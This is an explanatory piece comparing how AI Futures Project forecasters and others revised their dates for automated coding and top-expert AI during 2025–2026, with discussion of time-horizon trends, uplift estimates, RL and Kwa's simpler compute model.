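Automated Coder, the early milestone, is when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the late milestone, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table lists the medians from two 2026 AI Futures Project publications, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The last two dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI are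 calculated from a statement that those medians shifted earlier by about 1.5 years.

| Forecaster and milestone | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, automated coding | Not listed | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, top-expert AI | 2028 | December 2030 | About mid-2029 |
| Lifland, automated coding | 2030 | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Lifland, top-expert AI | 2031 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 |

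Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland pushed back his date for coding by about a year and a half and his date for top-expert AI by about three and a half years. The comparison isn't exact, because his 2030 date was for a slightly harder coding milestone. Still, his date for top-expert AI moved much further, which is what we would expect if he had decided that the last tasks needed a lot more RL.

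He gave different reasons. The AI Futures Project had corrected its old model and built a new one, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Lifland thought the new model made the period after automated coding too long because it left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy, so he set his own date for top-expert AI a year and a half earlier than the model's.

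Some newspapers exaggerated the change in the AI Futures Project's forecast by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. The most likely year can be well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

In April 2026, both forecasters moved both dates about a year and a half sooner. They now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months (Kokotajlo) or four and a half (Lifland), instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding would require, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change is worth

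log2(3) × 4 months ≈ 6 months

These revisions brought automated coding closer but barely changed the time from there to top-expert AI, so the two dates moved together.

AI Futures Project published its next update in August 2026, when its forecasts became slightly shorter again. It had added a way to forecast coding from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that automated coding would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time remaining was then

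log2((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which gives a date in spring 2028. Forecasts from the time horizon and from company revenue gave similar dates. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they might have subconsciously favoured their existing views.

The August update also showed more clearly how a training requirement affects the later date. In the earlier version of the model, researchers could benefit from better algorithms without waiting to train a new system. Adding training time made progress after automated coding somewhat slower. This delay applies to pretraining as well as RL, and Kokotajlo separately assumed faster progress after automated coding, so the effect on his final dates is hard to isolate. One reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put his median for top-expert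 AI before early 2029. AI Futures Project had posted no further update by late November.

### Forecasting models with one kind of compute

The AI Futures Model uses a single measure of effective compute rather than treating RL separately, and it assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would push his forecast a bit later, at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on. The August update also conceded that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability seemed "increasingly fraught".

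A user could still represent compute-intensive RL by raising the effective compute needed for top-expert AI. But other uncertain inputs can matter just as much. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that one assumption, whether time horizon growth will accelerate, could move the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

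Kwa's own model has eight inputs instead of 33. Its median date for AI automating more than 99% of AI research and development is in 2032. It also has one measure of effective compute, E, and the share of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E_half ÷ E)^v)

Here E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. Going from 20% to 99% of tasks multiplies f ÷ (1 − f) by 396, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 396^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the required growth is 3.9 to 10.9 orders of magnitude. Davidson's best guess of four orders of magnitude, which covers all cognitive tasks, would be near the bottom of that range.

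The model reaches 2032 despite such wide gaps because effective compute grows quickly. Kwa assumes that compute initially grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, together about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, and that automated research then speeds up efficiency gains. In his tests, raising 1/v alone moved the median into 2036 only when 1/v exceeded 3.6, which corresponds to a gap of more than nine orders of magnitude.

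Raising 1/v can reasonably represent a demanding RL requirement for later tasks, because the model separately fixes the share of tasks that AI could do in January 2026. However, the smooth curve can't represent a sudden increase in difficulty for the last tenth of tasks, or a shortage of environments that more compute wouldn't fix. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses and says the whole project took about 15 hours. He treats RL mainly as one of several things developers have found to scale, along with pretraining and inference, and thinks finding one or two more could keep progress going.

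### When RL drives the early forecast

Of these revisions, only Cotra's change of view clearly fits the pattern. Lifland's 2025 revisions roughly fit it but had a different cause. Greenblatt's 2025 revision was partly about RL, but it lowered the near-term forecast too. Kokotajlo and Lifland's early 2026 revisions moved both dates by similar amounts. Wiblin's revision was similar, since useful agents arrived about a year before he might have guessed and he brought his AGI date forward by about a year. In July 2026 he said that fully automated AI research felt plausible in 2028, whereas he had previously said 2029 or 2030.

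One reason is that the early milestone now also depends on RL. In 2023, a forecaster could imagine a larger language model achieving early automation with little RL. By 2026, the usual early milestone was automated coding, which developers had made their top priority for RL with verifiable rewards. If RL works better than expected, automated coding arrives sooner, and forecasters also become more optimistic about using RL for everything else. Greenblatt gave this as one of his reasons in 2026, when the software results raised his opinion of RL's effectiveness.

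The forecast dates for automated coding and full automation can still move apart if RL works much better on checkable tasks than on other work, because better RL would then bring forward only the date for automated coding. Greenblatt's 2026 revision partly fits this pattern. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he put automated coding somewhat earlier than Lifland did and top-expert AI somewhat later.

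Near-term forecasts are also too uncertain to use as a fixed reference point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* collected forecasts of when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and 2037 among the public.

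The 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours at the time of that survey. If it doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in under ten months, well before any of the three medians. A respondent who gave one of those answers and saw the trend continue would have to move their early date forward by a year or more, whatever they thought about the RL needed for the last tasks.
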